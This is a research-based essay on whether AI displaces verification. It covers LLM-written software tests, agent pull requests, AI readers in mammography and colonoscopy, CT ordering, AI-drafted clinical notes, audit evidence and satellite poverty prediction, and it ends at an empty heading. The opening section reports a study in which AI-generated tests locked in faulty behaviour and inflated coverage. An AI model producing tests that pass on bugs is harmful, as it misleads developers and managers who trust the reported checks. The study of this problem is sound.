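Suppose the shop promises free shipping on orders of $50 or more, but the new code gives it only to orders above $50. Someone who writes a test from the promise will expect an order of exactly $50 to ship free, so the test fails and reveals the bug. An AI that writes a test from the code may expect the same order to incur a shipping charge. That test passes, then starts to fail when a developer fixes the bug, as if the fix had broken something.

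Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, measured how often this happens. They inserted small faults into 145 past pull requests from three widely used Python projects, SciPy, Qiskit and pandas. They kept only faults that the project's own tests missed and that some test could detect. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, then wrote tests for the changed lines without seeing the correct version. The researchers ran each test on the faulty code and on the correct code:

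| Result on the faulty code | Result on the correct code | What the test does | Share of tests, by project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes | Fails | Locks in the fault | 8–17% |
| Fails | Passes | Reveals the fault | 2–5% |
| Passes | Passes | Misses the fault | 41–70% |
| Fails | Fails | Nothing useful | 16–37% |

In one SciPy example, the inserted fault made a function raise an error when called with its default settings, and the AI wrote a test that passed only if the function raised that error.

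Test generators usually keep a test only if it passes on the existing code, so they would normally discard the few tests that revealed a fault. Charoosaei and colleagues carried the tests that locked in faults forward through each project's later changes, and 83–91% still locked in their fault at the end. These tests also raise coverage, the share of the code that tests run, so a manager who tracks coverage would see an improvement.

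The faults were artificial, the model was small, and nobody read the tests before accepting them. A developer who knew the shipping rule might notice the wrong expectation at once. Stronger models may do better, particularly if they can read the project's documentation. Still, tests that expected faulty behavior outnumbered tests that revealed a fault by at least three to one in every project.

An AI writing tests can avoid copying the code's behavior into them if it never sees the code. In *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions*, Ma and Nasir U. (2026) gave five language models written requirements for ten real bugs and no source code. The models' expected results agreed more closely with the requirements than with the software's behavior. Ten bugs are too few to show how well this works in general, and somebody still has to write the requirements.

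### Whether developers test more or less with AI

The evidence so far suggests that AI leads developers to write more tests. *Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, Salzano and colleagues, 2026) compared 114,134 merged pull requests in 391 Java projects. About 18,000 showed signs of an AI agent's involvement. Overall, 60.1% of these changed test code, compared with 59.4% of the rest, which looks like no difference.

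However, agent use and testing habits both vary greatly between projects. When Milanese and colleagues compared changes of similar size within the same project, the odds that a pull request changed test code were 1.65 times as high with an agent. In a project where 60% of pull requests made without an agent change tests, about 71% of those made with one would.

Pull requests with agents added tests more often but modified or deleted existing ones less often. Leaving old tests unchanged could cause problems later, because a test can keep passing after the software's purpose has changed. Milanese and colleagues cite a benchmark in which coding agents could repair failing tests but did worst on tests that still passed but did not check the new behavior. Milanese and colleagues found no difference in how much of the changed production code the tests covered, but they could measure this in only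 95 projects.

The study included only merged changes, and some of the comparison group may have used AI without leaving a trace. It also did not record whether developers tried the software by hand, so it could not show whether a developer who wrote more automated tests with AI had stopped doing so.

Haque, Ingale and Csallner (2026) found in *Do Autonomous Agents Contribute Test Code?* that agents' pull requests included tests more often over time. But projects merged those with and without tests at similar rates, so reviewers may not have been insisting on tests.

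A pull request can include a test that does little to check the new code. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (Dipongkor et al., 2026) found that agents changed tests in 49.6% of the pull requests in which they changed code. Existing tests ran 61.5% of the changed lines in Java projects but only 27.0% in Python projects. When agents changed both code and tests, their tests raised coverage in 35.9% of the Java pull requests and 22.5% of the Python ones.

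These gaps may not be new. Milanese and colleagues cite a 2017 study of 61 open-source Java projects, which found that in half of the projects, developers changed tests in fewer than a quarter of their bug fixes. Where developers rarely wrote tests, AI has little testing to displace and could easily increase it.

### Staged release and production data as ground truth

Tests based on the same mistaken idea as the code can all pass even when the software overcharges shoppers for shipping. Observing software in use therefore provides the best available ground truth, and for many faults this evidence is easy to collect. A company that already monitors its orders can release a change to some shoppers, compare their orders with everyone else's, and withdraw the change within minutes if it causes problems.

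A staged release is more likely to reveal common faults than rare ones. Suppose an online shop takes 10,000 orders a day and gives a new version to 5% of shoppers, so the new version handles about 500 orders on the first day. A fault that blocks one order in ten will stop about 50, which the team will probably notice. A fault that blocks one in 1,000 has only a 39% chance of affecting any orders that day, and one failed order is easy to overlook. If a fault charges the wrong amount without producing an error, the team will find it only by comparing charges with the shop's rules or from complaints.

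Staged release also finds faults by exposing some customers to them. That may be acceptable for a misplaced button, since the team can undo the change quickly, but not for code that deletes customer records. AI can make the results harder to interpret. If a company merges three times as many changes, more of them may go out together, and the team has to work out which one caused a drop in sales.

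Bugs found after release can show how well earlier reviews worked. Yang and colleagues traced the lines changed by each bug fix back to the pull request that had last altered them. A language model then checked whether that pull request had introduced the bug. The researchers inspected 40 of the bugs in their collection, including some that reviewers had caught before merging, and found that 37 were real defects that a reviewer could have detected.

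A company could trace its own bugs in this way to the changes that caused them and see which of those changes its AI reviewer had passed. It could also compare changes that a person reviewed with changes that only AI reviewed, if it accounted for the likelihood that people review the riskier ones.

None of the studies of review behavior traced a production failure to a check that AI had displaced. To do so, researchers would need to know which change caused the failure and what checks that change would have received without AI. They could at least combine He and colleagues' review data with the company's bug and outage records to find out whether changes that no person reviewed caused more trouble for customers.

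## AI readings and confirmatory tests in medicine

In medicine, reading a scan and confirming what it shows are separate steps. A radiologist who sees a suspicious spot on a mammogram (an X-ray of the breast) gives an opinion, and a pathologist who examines tissue from the spot finds out whether it is cancer. An AI reading removes an empirical check if it replaces the pathologist's examination, but only a human review if it replaces a second radiologist's opinion. It can also lead a doctor to order or cancel a further scan.

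### AI in place of a second radiologist

European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read each screening mammogram, as *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* notes. If the readers suspect cancer, the program recalls the woman for further tests, which may include a biopsy.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this standard double reading or to reading with AI. The AI scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10 (*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*). The AI also helped the radiologists detect suspicious areas.

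The researchers then followed the women for two years and counted interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed after a screening that did not detect them and before the next one was due. ecancer's *AI supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* gives the counts:

| | Reading with AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
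| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Interval cancers were 12% less common with AI, but this difference could easily be due to chance, since the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial was designed to rule out an increase of 20% or more, and it did. In both groups, 98.5% of women without cancer correctly got a clear result. Earlier results from the trial showed that AI reduced radiologists' reading work by 44%.

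AI replaced some readings but not the tests that follow them. *Augmentation or erosion?* summarizes the trial's interim results, in which radiologists recalled 2.2% of women when they used AI and 2.0% when they did not. Follow-up tests therefore did not become rarer. The AI that substituted for the second reader was also tested against ground truth, and interval cancers showed what the readers had missed.

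The rise from 73.8% to 80.5% needs careful interpretation. The two groups were formed at random and nearly equal in size, so they should have contained about the same number of cancers. Yet screening with AI found 76 more cancers, while only 11 fewer appeared in the next two years. Without AI, most of the additional cancers would therefore probably not have been detected within two years. Finding a dangerous tumor that early can save a life, but some slow-growing tumors would never have caused harm, and two years of follow-up is too short to show which are which.

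Radiologists may be able to give up still more of the reading. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes the ScreenTrustCAD trial, in which an AI and one radiologist found at least as many cancers as two radiologists. The AI alone found about 2% fewer than two radiologists, which was within the margin the trial allowed.

*Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that in Denmark's national program, recalls for follow-up tests fell by about a fifth with AI, while cancers found rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 screenings. Most of the avoided recalls would have been false alarms, so this looks like efficient displacement.

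In Germany, the share of biopsies that found cancer rose from 59.2% to 64.5% with AI, and cancers found rose from 5.7 to 6.7 per 1,000 women. These figures imply that biopsies also rose, from about 9.6 to 10.4 per 1,000 women. The Danish and German figures come from routine screening, not randomized trials, so differences between the women or the radiologists may explain part of the change.

### AI in place of the pathologist

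A bowel polyp is a small growth on the lining of the bowel. Some polyps, called adenomas, can develop into cancer, while others, such as most small hyperplastic polyps, are harmless. In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel, removes nearly every polyp, and sends the tissue to a pathologist. Doctors can also try to identify a polyp by its appearance on the screen, a method called optical diagnosis. AI systems can now do this during the procedure, labeling each polyp as an adenoma or not.

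Optical diagnosis could avoid laboratory tests in two ways. Under a "resect and discard" policy, the doctor removes a tiny polyp and throws it away without a laboratory examination. Under "diagnose and leave", the doctor leaves a tiny polyp in the rectum or the lower colon if it looks harmless, which avoids both the removal and the examination.

A pathologist's examination of a small polyp often has little value for finding cancer. Lagström, Bräuner and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic performance of real-time characterization in artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy*, note that doctors must remove more than 2,000 polyps of 5 mm or less to prevent one case of bowel cancer. Gibiino, Binda and colleagues (2025), in *Resect and Retrieve Colorectal Polyps*, cite estimates that discarding such polyps unexamined would save the United States between $33 million and over $1 billion a year.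 But the pathologist's result also helps determine when the patient should have the next colonoscopy, so a wrong label can bring the patient back too early or too late even if the polyp would never have become cancer.

The European and American societies for gastrointestinal endoscopy have proposed how accurate optical diagnosis should be before it replaces pathology. Sensitivity is the share of adenomas that the doctor or AI labels as adenomas, and specificity is the share of other polyps labeled as non-adenomas.

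| Policy | European threshold | American threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnose and leave | Sensitivity of at least 90% and specificity of at least 80% | At least 90% of polyps labeled "not adenoma" really are not adenomas |
| Resect and discard | Sensitivity and specificity of at least 80% | Same date for the next colonoscopy as with pathology in at least 90% of cases |

Lagström and colleagues tested one AI system, GI Genius, at four Danish centers by comparing its labels with pathology for 184 tiny polyps in the rectum and lower colon. Its sensitivity was 93%, but its specificity was only 33%. It labeled 31 of the polyps "not adenoma", and a hospital that followed it would have left those in place. Eight of them were adenomas, so only 74% of these labels were right. The system gave no label for another 33 polyps.

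An earlier study of GI Genius cited by Lagström and colleagues found a specificity of 93.2% and correct "not adenoma" labels in 97.6% of cases. Errors in the pathology results used as ground truth may explain part of the difference between the two studies. Tissue can break up during removal, and pathologists sometimes mistake a tiny adenoma for normal tissue, which would make a correct AI label look wrong. Lagström and colleagues doubt that this explains the whole difference.

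The mix of polyps also matters, as the mix of pages did for the checkout tool. In the Danish sample, 62.5% of the 184 polyps were adenomas. At that rate, a system that only just met the European threshold for leaving polyps in place would be correct about 83% of the time when it labeled a polyp harmless, which is too low for the American threshold. It would meet both thresholds only where fewer than about 47% of such polyps were adenomas.

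Doctors can do optical diagnosis of colorectal polyps without AI, and AI has added little to their accuracy. Hassan, Maselli and colleagues (2024), in *Computer-aided diagnosis for the resect-and-discard strategy for colorectal polyps*, combined earlier studies and concluded that AI neither helped nor harmed the resect-and-discard strategy. Doctors made about 12% fewer wrong diagnoses with AI, but this evidence was of low certainty. Hassan and Repici (2024), in *Computer-Aided Diagnosis for Leaving Colorectal Polyps In Situ*, found that doctors would have wrongly left about 8% of potentially dangerous polyps in place, with or without AI. Those decisions were simulated, and doctors might have chosen differently if the polyps had really been left in place.

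A larger study of everyday practice in Montreal had a similar result. *Computer-Assisted Versus Unassisted Optical Diagnosis of Colorectal Polyps* (Oleksiw, Medawar and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 1,827 tiny polyps. Doctors correctly identified 85.6% of adenomas with AI and 83.8% without, a difference that could be due to chance. The AI's own labels were correct for only 76.1% of adenomas. The doctors chose whether to use AI when it was available, so the cases with and without AI may have differed.

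Doctors using AI may be accurate enough for some polyps and not others. *Author commentary on Megan Oleksiw et al* (2026) describes a reanalysis of an earlier randomized trial, in which the doctors using AI met the American threshold for discarding polyps only when the polyps were 3 mm or smaller. They met the threshold for leaving polyps in place in the rectum and lower colon at all sizes up to 10 mm.

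### Whether doctors have stopped sending polyps to pathology

Few doctors seem to have stopped sending tiny polyps to pathology, even where guidelines allow them to. England's bowel cancer screening program recommends discarding small, benign-looking polyps without pathology in certain cases, and the European society accepts leaving some in place. Yet Gibiino and colleagues describe resect and discard as "barely implemented" in the United States and Europe, even at academic centers where doctors' optical diagnoses had met the societies' thresholds. Better AI alone may not change practice much.

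In *Endoscopist and Patients' Values and Preferences on Artificial Intelligence in Endoscopy*, Ahmad, de Groof and colleagues (2026) surveyed 476 doctors and other practitioners who perform endoscopies. About 68% said they would be willing to leave a tiny polyp in the rectum or lower colon on the basis of optical diagnosis. About the same share said they would feel more comfortable leaving a hyperplastic polyp if an AI supported the diagnosis. The survey took place in early 2023 and recruited people through a newsletter and committee members' emails, so respondents may have been unusually interested in AI. It also didn't measure how many polyps they actually left.

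British guidance does not yet support using AI to classify colorectal polyps in routine care. NICE, the body that advises the National Health Service on treatments and technologies, restricts this use to research in *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies to help detect or characterise colorectal polyps* (2026). The guidance does allow the service to use six AI systems for four years to find polyps, while companies collect more evidence. NICE found the evidence on classification limited and inconsistent. Some studies tested the AI without a doctor's judgment, and some reported only the diagnoses made with high confidence. Experts also told NICE that some systems label sessile serrated lesions as unimportant, although these flat, hard-to-see polyps can become cancerous.

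So far, AI in colonoscopy may have increased laboratory work. AI that helps doctors find polyps mostly leads them to find more small ones, which under current practice they remove and send to a pathologist. NICE warned that this could raise laboratory costs and lead to more repeat colonoscopies. Four of the systems it assessed can both find and classify polyps, so one product could increase the demand for pathology by finding more polyps and reduce it by classifying them.

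### AI as a prompt for a further scan

An AI reading can also affect whether a doctor orders the next test. In a pneumothorax, air leaks into the space around a lung and can make the lung collapse. A small pneumothorax is easy to miss on a chest X-ray. The reference standard is a CT scan, which builds a detailed picture from many X-rays. CT scans cost more, take longer and expose the patient to more radiation, so an AI that reads chest X-rays well might let doctors order fewer of them.

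In *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, Cırıl, Yıldız and Akarca (2026) expected this too. They showed 20 chest X-rays online to 231 doctors working in Turkish emergency departments. Ten of the patients had a pneumothorax, which was obvious on five X-rays and subtle on five. For each X-ray, the doctors said whether they saw a pneumothorax. They then saw the same image with the AI's output and said whether they would order a CT scan.

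| X-rays | Would order a CT before seeing the AI's output | Would order a CT afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| All | 8.1% | 26.7% |
| Obvious pneumothorax | 2.2% | 30.0% |
| Subtle pneumothorax | 15.8% | 51.1% |
| No pneumothorax | 7.1% | 12.8% |
| All, leaving out inconsistent answers | 11.5% | 16.7% |

The AI seems to have helped doctors with subtle cases. They initially answered "no pneumothorax" 339 times when a subtle one was present, and 211 of those times they chose a CT after seeing the AI's output. This resembles the checkout example in which a warning made a user test worth running. Even so, about 80% of the doctors said at the end that AI could reduce unnecessary CT scans.

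The size of the increase is unreliable because the two questions differed. Before seeing the AI's output, doctors could choose "yes", "no", or "not sure, I would order a CT". A doctor who saw a pneumothorax and wanted a CT to examine it further would probably answer "yes", which Cırıl and colleagues counted as not ordering one. The second question asked about CT directly. This difference may explain much of the increase for obvious cases, which doctors had already recognized 93% of the time.

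In addition, 30.2% of the pairs of answers were inconsistent. For example, some doctors said they saw a pneumothorax and didn't ask for a CT, then said the AI had made them drop one. Without these pairs, the overall increase shrinks from 18.6 to 5.1 percentage points, and the increase for patients without a pneumothorax disappears.

Every AI output in the simulation was correct, so the results cannot show what doctors do after a false alarm or a false all-clear. Half of the patients had a pneumothorax, a much higher share than in an ordinary emergency department. Where most X-rays are normal, the AI's effect on the number of CT scans would depend mainly on how doctors respond when it marks nothing. The simulation provides some evidence that doctors then order fewer scans. They had wanted a CT 164 times for patients without a pneumothorax, and in 57 of those cases they dropped it after the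 AI marked nothing. They missed no pneumothorax by dropping these scans, but only because the AI was right.

Studies of real test orders also give mixed results. Cırıl and colleagues cite EmbED, a five-center study of a tool built into patients' electronic records. CT use fell by 6% to 10% among doctors who had ordered many scans and rose slightly among those who had ordered few. Decision support had no significant effect in a Calgary trial that randomly assigned groups to use it or not. Neither result shows how an AI's reading of an X-ray would affect testing, but the first fits the idea that free advice can reduce testing among doctors who order many tests and increase it among those who order few.

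There is even less evidence on biopsies. *Artificial Intelligence in Endoscopic Ultrasonography for Gastrointestinal Subepithelial Lesions* (Merola, Sosa-Valencia et al., 2026) reviews 31 studies of AI that reads ultrasound images of growths beneath the lining of the digestive tract. None of the studies used AI to select which growths to sample and then tracked the outcomes. They measured whether the AI identified the growth correctly, so they cannot show whether using AI would lead doctors to take fewer or better samples.

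### What clinicians do when the AI is wrong

A false all-clear from AI does the most damage if it also leads a doctor to cancel the test that would have exposed the error. Experiments on wrong AI advice have mostly measured its effect on the doctor's diagnosis rather than on the decision to test. Cırıl and colleagues cite a mammography experiment in Cologne in which inexperienced readers were the most likely to follow incorrect AI suggestions. In a Taiwanese study of chest X-rays, the least experienced readers gained the most from AI. Inexperienced readers may therefore benefit most from good AI advice and also be harmed most by bad advice.

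Believing that advice comes from an AI can also affect doctors' judgment. In another experiment that Cırıl and colleagues cite, doctors were less accurate when an incorrect suggestion written by expert physicians was labeled as coming from an AI. The experiment separates the effect of the label from the quality of the advice, which most comparisons of doctors with and without AI cannot do.

The Montreal doctors followed the AI less readily. The AI alone missed almost a quarter of the adenomas, but doctors using it missed about 14%, roughly the same as doctors working without it. Those using it must have overruled many of its mistakes. A pathologist would also examine the polyps, so the study cannot show whether the doctors would have been as careful, or as ready to trust the AI, without that check.

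Whether a wrong reading harms a patient depends partly on what the care team can still do about it. In *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*, Greengrass (2026) argues that an incorrect AI suggestion should not by itself be able to close a diagnosis or trigger a serious action, and that doctors should not treat the absence of an alert as proof that nothing is wrong. A CT scan after a doubtful X-ray meets this standard, but discarding a removed polyp does not, because nobody can examine the tissue later. If a doctor wrongly leaves a polyp in place, a later colonoscopy may still find it.

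### Checking AI-drafted notes

Clinicians also use AI to write discharge summaries and referral letters, which other clinicians rely on when treating the patient. In *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues (2026) surveyed 126 doctors, nurses and public health specialists at a Romanian hospital and its affiliated university. Fifty-six of them used generative AI, mostly ChatGPT, for documentation at least once a week. They reported checking an average of 70.3% of its outputs line by line before adding them to the record.

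Thirty-six of the 56 had seen at least one error that could have affected a patient's care, such as a wrong dose or an invented finding. They said they checked 74% of outputs, compared with 64% for the others. This fits the laboratory finding that people check an automated aid more after seeing it fail, but checking more could also be why they had seen an error. Users who trusted AI more said they checked less.

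These figures do not show that the unchecked 30% was a mistake. Users may have read routine letters quickly and saved their attention for prescriptions and test results. They estimated that AI saved them 26 minutes a day, and reading every line would use up some of that time. They may also have overstated how much they checked. The survey did not cover how closely they checked text from a colleague or a template, so it cannot show whether AI reduced their checking.

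A clinician who reads every line of an AI-written discharge summary may still not notice that it leaves out something important, such as an allergy, because the summary can seem complete without it. Stoiacovici and colleagues cite a blind comparison of 100 discharge summaries in which AI-written ones were as good overall as doctors' but contained more errors, mostly omissions. To find an omission, the clinician has to compare the draft with the patient's record. If the record itself is wrong, only the patient or a new test can reveal the error.

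### What keeps confirmatory tests in place

Medicine has kept most of its confirmatory tests partly because doctors expect blame for skipping them. Gibiino and colleagues attribute the slow adoption of resect and discard mostly to fear that a patient will trace a cancer to a polyp the doctor threw away. In the survey by Ahmad and colleagues, 47% of practitioners worried about liability for errors involving AI, and 56% thought the person performing the procedure should be responsible for them. Unlike the manager who cancels a user test, a doctor who discards a polyp may face a lawsuit and often does not personally benefit from the savings. Fear of blame therefore preserves both useful tests and tests that cost more than they are worth.

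Protocols have a similar effect. Guidelines in Europe and the United States base the date of the next colonoscopy on the pathologist's findings, so a doctor who discards a polyp lacks information that the guidelines require. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* notes that Germany's program requires two independent radiologists to interpret each mammogram. AI cannot replace a required reading unless the program changes its rules, which it can do if trials support the change. By contrast, only about one in five of the Romanian clinicians surveyed knew of any institutional rules on generative AI, and each user decided how much to check.

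Payment rules can also slow AI's displacement of confirmatory tests. NICE lets hospitals pay for the six polyp-finding systems from the health service's core budget, but polyp classification must be funded by research money, companies or another source. In the survey by Ahmad and colleagues, 72% of practitioners said reimbursement was important for using AI in daily practice. A health system could speed displacement by paying for AI classification and no longer paying for pathology on tiny polyps.

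The evidence for these explanations comes mainly from the rules and from what doctors say, not from experiments that changed liability or payment and then counted tests.

Trials also protect confirmatory testing temporarily, because researchers cannot measure an AI's accuracy without ground truth. Lagström and colleagues needed a pathologist's diagnosis of the polyps to discover that the AI had mislabeled so many. NICE wants further studies of how well doctors and AI classify polyps together, and these will also need pathology. A hospital that later adopts resect and discard will stop collecting evidence of its diagnoses' accuracy unless it continues to send some polyps to the laboratory or audits the diagnoses another way. European guidelines recommend such audits, but *Diagnostic performance and agreement of auditors* notes that it remains unclear how to conduct them and how closely auditors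 who review images or video would agree with pathologists.

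## AI in financial audits and in household surveys

Auditing standards require evidence-gathering in financial audits, much as medical guidelines keep many laboratory tests in place. Auditors must collect enough evidence to support their opinion on a company's accounts, whatever their software shows. National household surveys have less protection because governments and donors must keep renewing their funding, and one budget decision can stop dozens of surveys.

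### How auditors rank evidence

Suppose the online shop also sells to other businesses on credit. Its ledger, the record of its transactions, lists 2,000 unpaid invoices and a large stock of goods. An auditor has several ways to find out whether the customers really owe this money and the goods really exist:

| Kind of evidence | What the auditor does | Where the information comes from |
|---|---|---|
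| Outside confirmation | Asks customers what they owe, or the bank what the shop holds | People outside the company |
| Physical count | Counts the stock, or watches the shop's staff count it | The auditor's own observation |
| Inspection of documents | Compares ledger entries with contracts, invoices and delivery records | Outsiders or the company, depending on the document |
| Analysis of the ledger | Looks for unusual amounts, dates or patterns | The company |

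A customer's reply is a statement, not an empirical check like a stock count. But it comes from outside the company, and few customers would confirm a debt they don't owe.

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) regulates audits of companies listed in the United States. Under its standard on audit evidence, *AS 1105*, information from a knowledgeable, independent source is generally more reliable than information from inside the company alone. Evidence the auditor obtains directly is also more reliable than indirect evidence, as are original documents than copies. A company's own records are more reliable if it has effective controls over them, such as software that stops a manager from changing an invoice unnoticed.

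The regulator's staff guidance, *Evaluating relevance and reliability of audit evidence obtained from external sources*, adds that an auditor cannot make up for poor-quality evidence by collecting more of the same type. This limits what the auditor gains by having an AI read all 2,000 ledger entries instead of a sample of 60.

### Screening every transaction

Reading every entry has a clear advantage over sampling when the aim is to find a rare anomaly. If a ledger contains one invoice for a strangely round sum, entered at midnight, a random sample of 60 has only a 3% chance of including it, while an AI that screens the whole ledger will probably flag it.

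But suppose a manager has invented 100 of the 2,000 invoices and given them ordinary amounts and dates. The AI may flag none of them, because nothing in the ledger distinguishes them from real sales. If the auditor instead writes to the customers named on 60 randomly chosen invoices, her sample has about a 96% chance of including at least one invented invoice. If the manager had invented only 20, the chance would be 46%. A customer's denial or failure to reply would give her a reason to investigate.

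Screening and confirmation therefore catch different errors, and an auditor can use screening to decide where to send some of the confirmation letters. Harmful displacement would occur if she sent too few letters because the AI found no problems.

An AI that reads every contract can similarly miss a side agreement that the shop left out of its files, such as a private promise that a customer can return everything it bought. The auditor can ask the customer whether such an agreement exists, a procedure mentioned in the PCAOB's *AS 2310*, the US standard on confirmations.

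Outside evidence can also pass through the company before it reaches the auditor. For example, the shop might download its bank statement and forward the file. An AI could match every payment to the ledger in seconds, but the match would prove little if someone at the shop had altered the file.

### What regulators have found

In 2024, the Financial Reporting Council, the UK's audit regulator, examined how the country's six largest audit firms approve automated tools. Its *Thematic Review* (2025) found that firms were beginning to use AI in these tools, including machine learning that can screen all of a client's journal entries or sales for unusual patterns. The firms tested whether their tools worked as intended, for instance by comparing a tool's output with the expected result. But none formally measured how the tools affected audit quality.

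The firms mostly monitored how many audit teams used the more popular tools, and they typically did so to manage software licenses. One firm compared usage with targets. These counts cannot show whether teams that use AI catch more errors, or whether they send fewer confirmations and inspect fewer documents.

The findings describe an early stage of adoption, when the firms used generative AI only in aids such as chatbots. The FRC has since issued guidance on generative AI and AI agents. The guidance's examples include summarizing board minutes and reviewing contracts for tests of revenue, according to *FRC guidance on AI tools in audit engagements*, published by the accountancy body ACCA. Firms remain accountable for audit quality.

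In June 2024 the PCAOB, the US audit regulator, amended its standards to reduce the risk that auditors who use data analysis issue an opinion without enough appropriate evidence (Deloitte, *PCAOB Clarifies Requirements Related to Use of Technology-Assisted Analysis*, 2024). According to the PCAOB's summary of the amendments, an auditor who uses one procedure for several purposes should achieve each of them. An auditor who screens a ledger for risky invoices therefore cannot assume that the screening also proves the other invoices are real.

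The amendments also cover the forwarded bank statement. Auditors must find out where such electronic information came from and how the company handled it, and must test it (PCAOB, 2025). The amendments apply to fiscal years beginning on or after December 15, 2025, so for calendar-year companies, the first audits under them will cover 2026 and finish in 2027.

Audit quality continued to improve across a broad range of the firms that the US regulator inspected in 2025, according to *Audit Deficiency Rates Getting Better, PCAOB Says* (Bramwell, 2026). The effect of AI on this overall trend cannot be separated from that of better training or supervision, and the inspections took place before the new rules applied.

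Researchers could measure displacement by comparing similar audits with and without AI screening and counting the confirmations, stock counts and documents inspected. They would also need to record which invoices the auditors chose. Auditors might learn more from 30 letters about the riskiest invoices than from 60 about routine ones, so a lower count alone would not show that an audit had become worse.

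Audit firms have reason to collect less evidence, because doing so saves staff time and investors bear much of the loss if the accounts are wrong. They also have reason to promote AI, which can attract other business. *UK regulator warns audit firms over independence risks of hyping AI insights* (Hodge, 2026) reports that the FRC has warned firms against exaggerating their use of AI to sell clients additional services.

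### Predicting household wealth from satellite images

In a household survey, interviewers visit a sample of homes and ask about topics such as income, health and possessions. The Demographic and Health Surveys (DHS) have done this in more than 90 low- and middle-income countries since 1984. BenYishay (2025) explains in *Can AI help beat poverty?* that such surveys take place every few years at best, and that their samples are usually too small to give reliable figures for a particular district. Satellites, by contrast, photograph nearly every village at least twice a month.

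To estimate wealth from these images, researchers train a model on satellite pictures of surveyed places and the wealth recorded there, then apply it to places that no interviewer visited. Without surveys, they would have no wealth figures for training the model or measuring its errors.

In *Debiasing Machine Learning Predictions for Causal Inference Without Additional Ground Truth Data* (2025), Pettersson, Jerzak and Daoud used about 69,000 survey clusters of 20 to 30 households each, from 30 African countries. They measured wealth on a scale from 0 to 100 based on what households owned. In places held out of the training data, their models explained 74% to 76% of the variation in wealth.

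Models can be less accurate for groups with fewer households in the training surveys. BenYishay and his colleagues found that models predicted poverty in Ghana better for households headed by men than for those headed by women. This was partly because the training surveys included fewer households headed by women.

### Predictions pulled toward the average

Wealth models tend to overestimate the wealth of poor places and underestimate that of rich ones. Suppose a model's training data includes one village with a wealth score of 80 that looks like thousands of others with scores near 70. Predicting close to 70 for all of them keeps the average error small but underestimates the wealth of the village that scored 80.

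Pettersson and colleagues describe predicted wealth as *k* times true wealth, plus a constant *m* and random error. For their models, *k* is 0.79, so a true difference of 10 points between places became a predicted difference of about 7.9.

This can make an aid program look less effective than it is. Suppose a program raises average wealth from 40 to 45 in randomly chosen villages, while the other villages stay at 40. The average predictions are 0.79 × 45 + *m* and 0.79 × 40 + *m*. The *m* cancels when one is subtracted from the other, so the program appears to have raised wealth by 3.95 points instead of 5. A donor that funds only programs with a gain of at least 4.5 would wrongly reject it. Adding more villages would make the estimate more precise, but it would still center on 3.95.

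If *k* is known from earlier surveys, researchers can divide the estimated effect by it and recover the 5 points. Pettersson and colleagues also developed a more flexible correction and tested it on aid projects funded by the World Bank and the Chinese government. They estimated the projects' effects by comparing places near them with other places, first using survey data and then using predictions. The two sets of estimates differed by an average of 0.69 points without the correction and 0.57 with it. Such corrections need no new survey, but they assume that the errors measured in old surveys still apply. Researchers can also correct predictions with a small new sample.

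Researchers can also train the model differently. *Using Satellite Imagery and Machine Learning to Estimate the Livelihood Impact* (2021), a study of electricity access in Uganda, divides places into five wealth groups and penalizes the model for systematic errors in any group. When Pettersson and colleagues tried this, *k* rose to 0.99, but the models explained only 67% to 70% of the variation in wealth. So a map that is less accurate overall can be better for judging an aid program.

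A program can also change satellite images without making anyone richer. If villages with good roads are usually wealthier, a model will learn to predict more wealth where there are roads. When an aid agency then builds a road, the predicted wealth may rise even if household incomes do not. *Using Satellite Imagery and Deep Learning to Evaluate the Impact* (2021) warns of this and recommends leaving the program's own roads out of the measurement. This error can exaggerate a program's effect, and dividing by *k* could exaggerate it further.

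### A cash program that phone data failed to measure

Phone records can also predict poverty. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Togo used patterns in people's calls and spending to identify poor residents for a cash program called Novissi. In *Estimating Impact with Surveys versus Digital Traces*, Aiken, Bellue and colleagues (2023) tested whether phone records could also show if the money had helped.

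The program randomly assigned 27,673 people to receive five monthly payments of about $13 to $15.50, while 21,410 others had to wait. Interviewers then surveyed both groups by phone. The researchers also trained models to predict people's survey answers from their phone records and compared the predicted answers of the two groups.

According to the survey, the payments slightly improved food security (by 0.064 standard deviations), mental health (0.072) and people's view of their economic status (0.04). *Mobile Phone Data Compared to Household Surveys to Evaluate the Impact*, a summary by J-PAL, a research network that specializes in randomized trials, reports that models trained on data from before the program detected no meaningful effects. Models trained on later data detected improvements of 0.030 in mental health and 0.031 in access to health care, but gave no reliable estimate for food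 security. A government that relied on these models could have concluded that the payments did not help people eat better.

Aiken and colleagues suggest several reasons for the failure. The participants were all poor, so there was little variation for a model to detect, and the payments brought modest, short-term relief instead of a lasting change in wealth. The payments also slightly increased phone use, which may have changed the link between people's phone records and their well-being.

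The survey also had weaknesses, since only 42% of the people called took part and they reported on their own well-being. But participation did not differ significantly between the two groups, so comparing them is still informative.

Satellite predictions have done better in some evaluations. Aiken and colleagues cite a study of one-time $1,000 payments in Kenya, in which estimates based on housing visible from space were similar to survey estimates but less precise. Better housing bought with a large payment is easier to see from space than a few months of better meals. The Togo result therefore shows that a model that can identify poor people may not be able to measure whether a program helped them, but it does not rule out using such models to evaluate some programs.

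### The survey cuts of 2025

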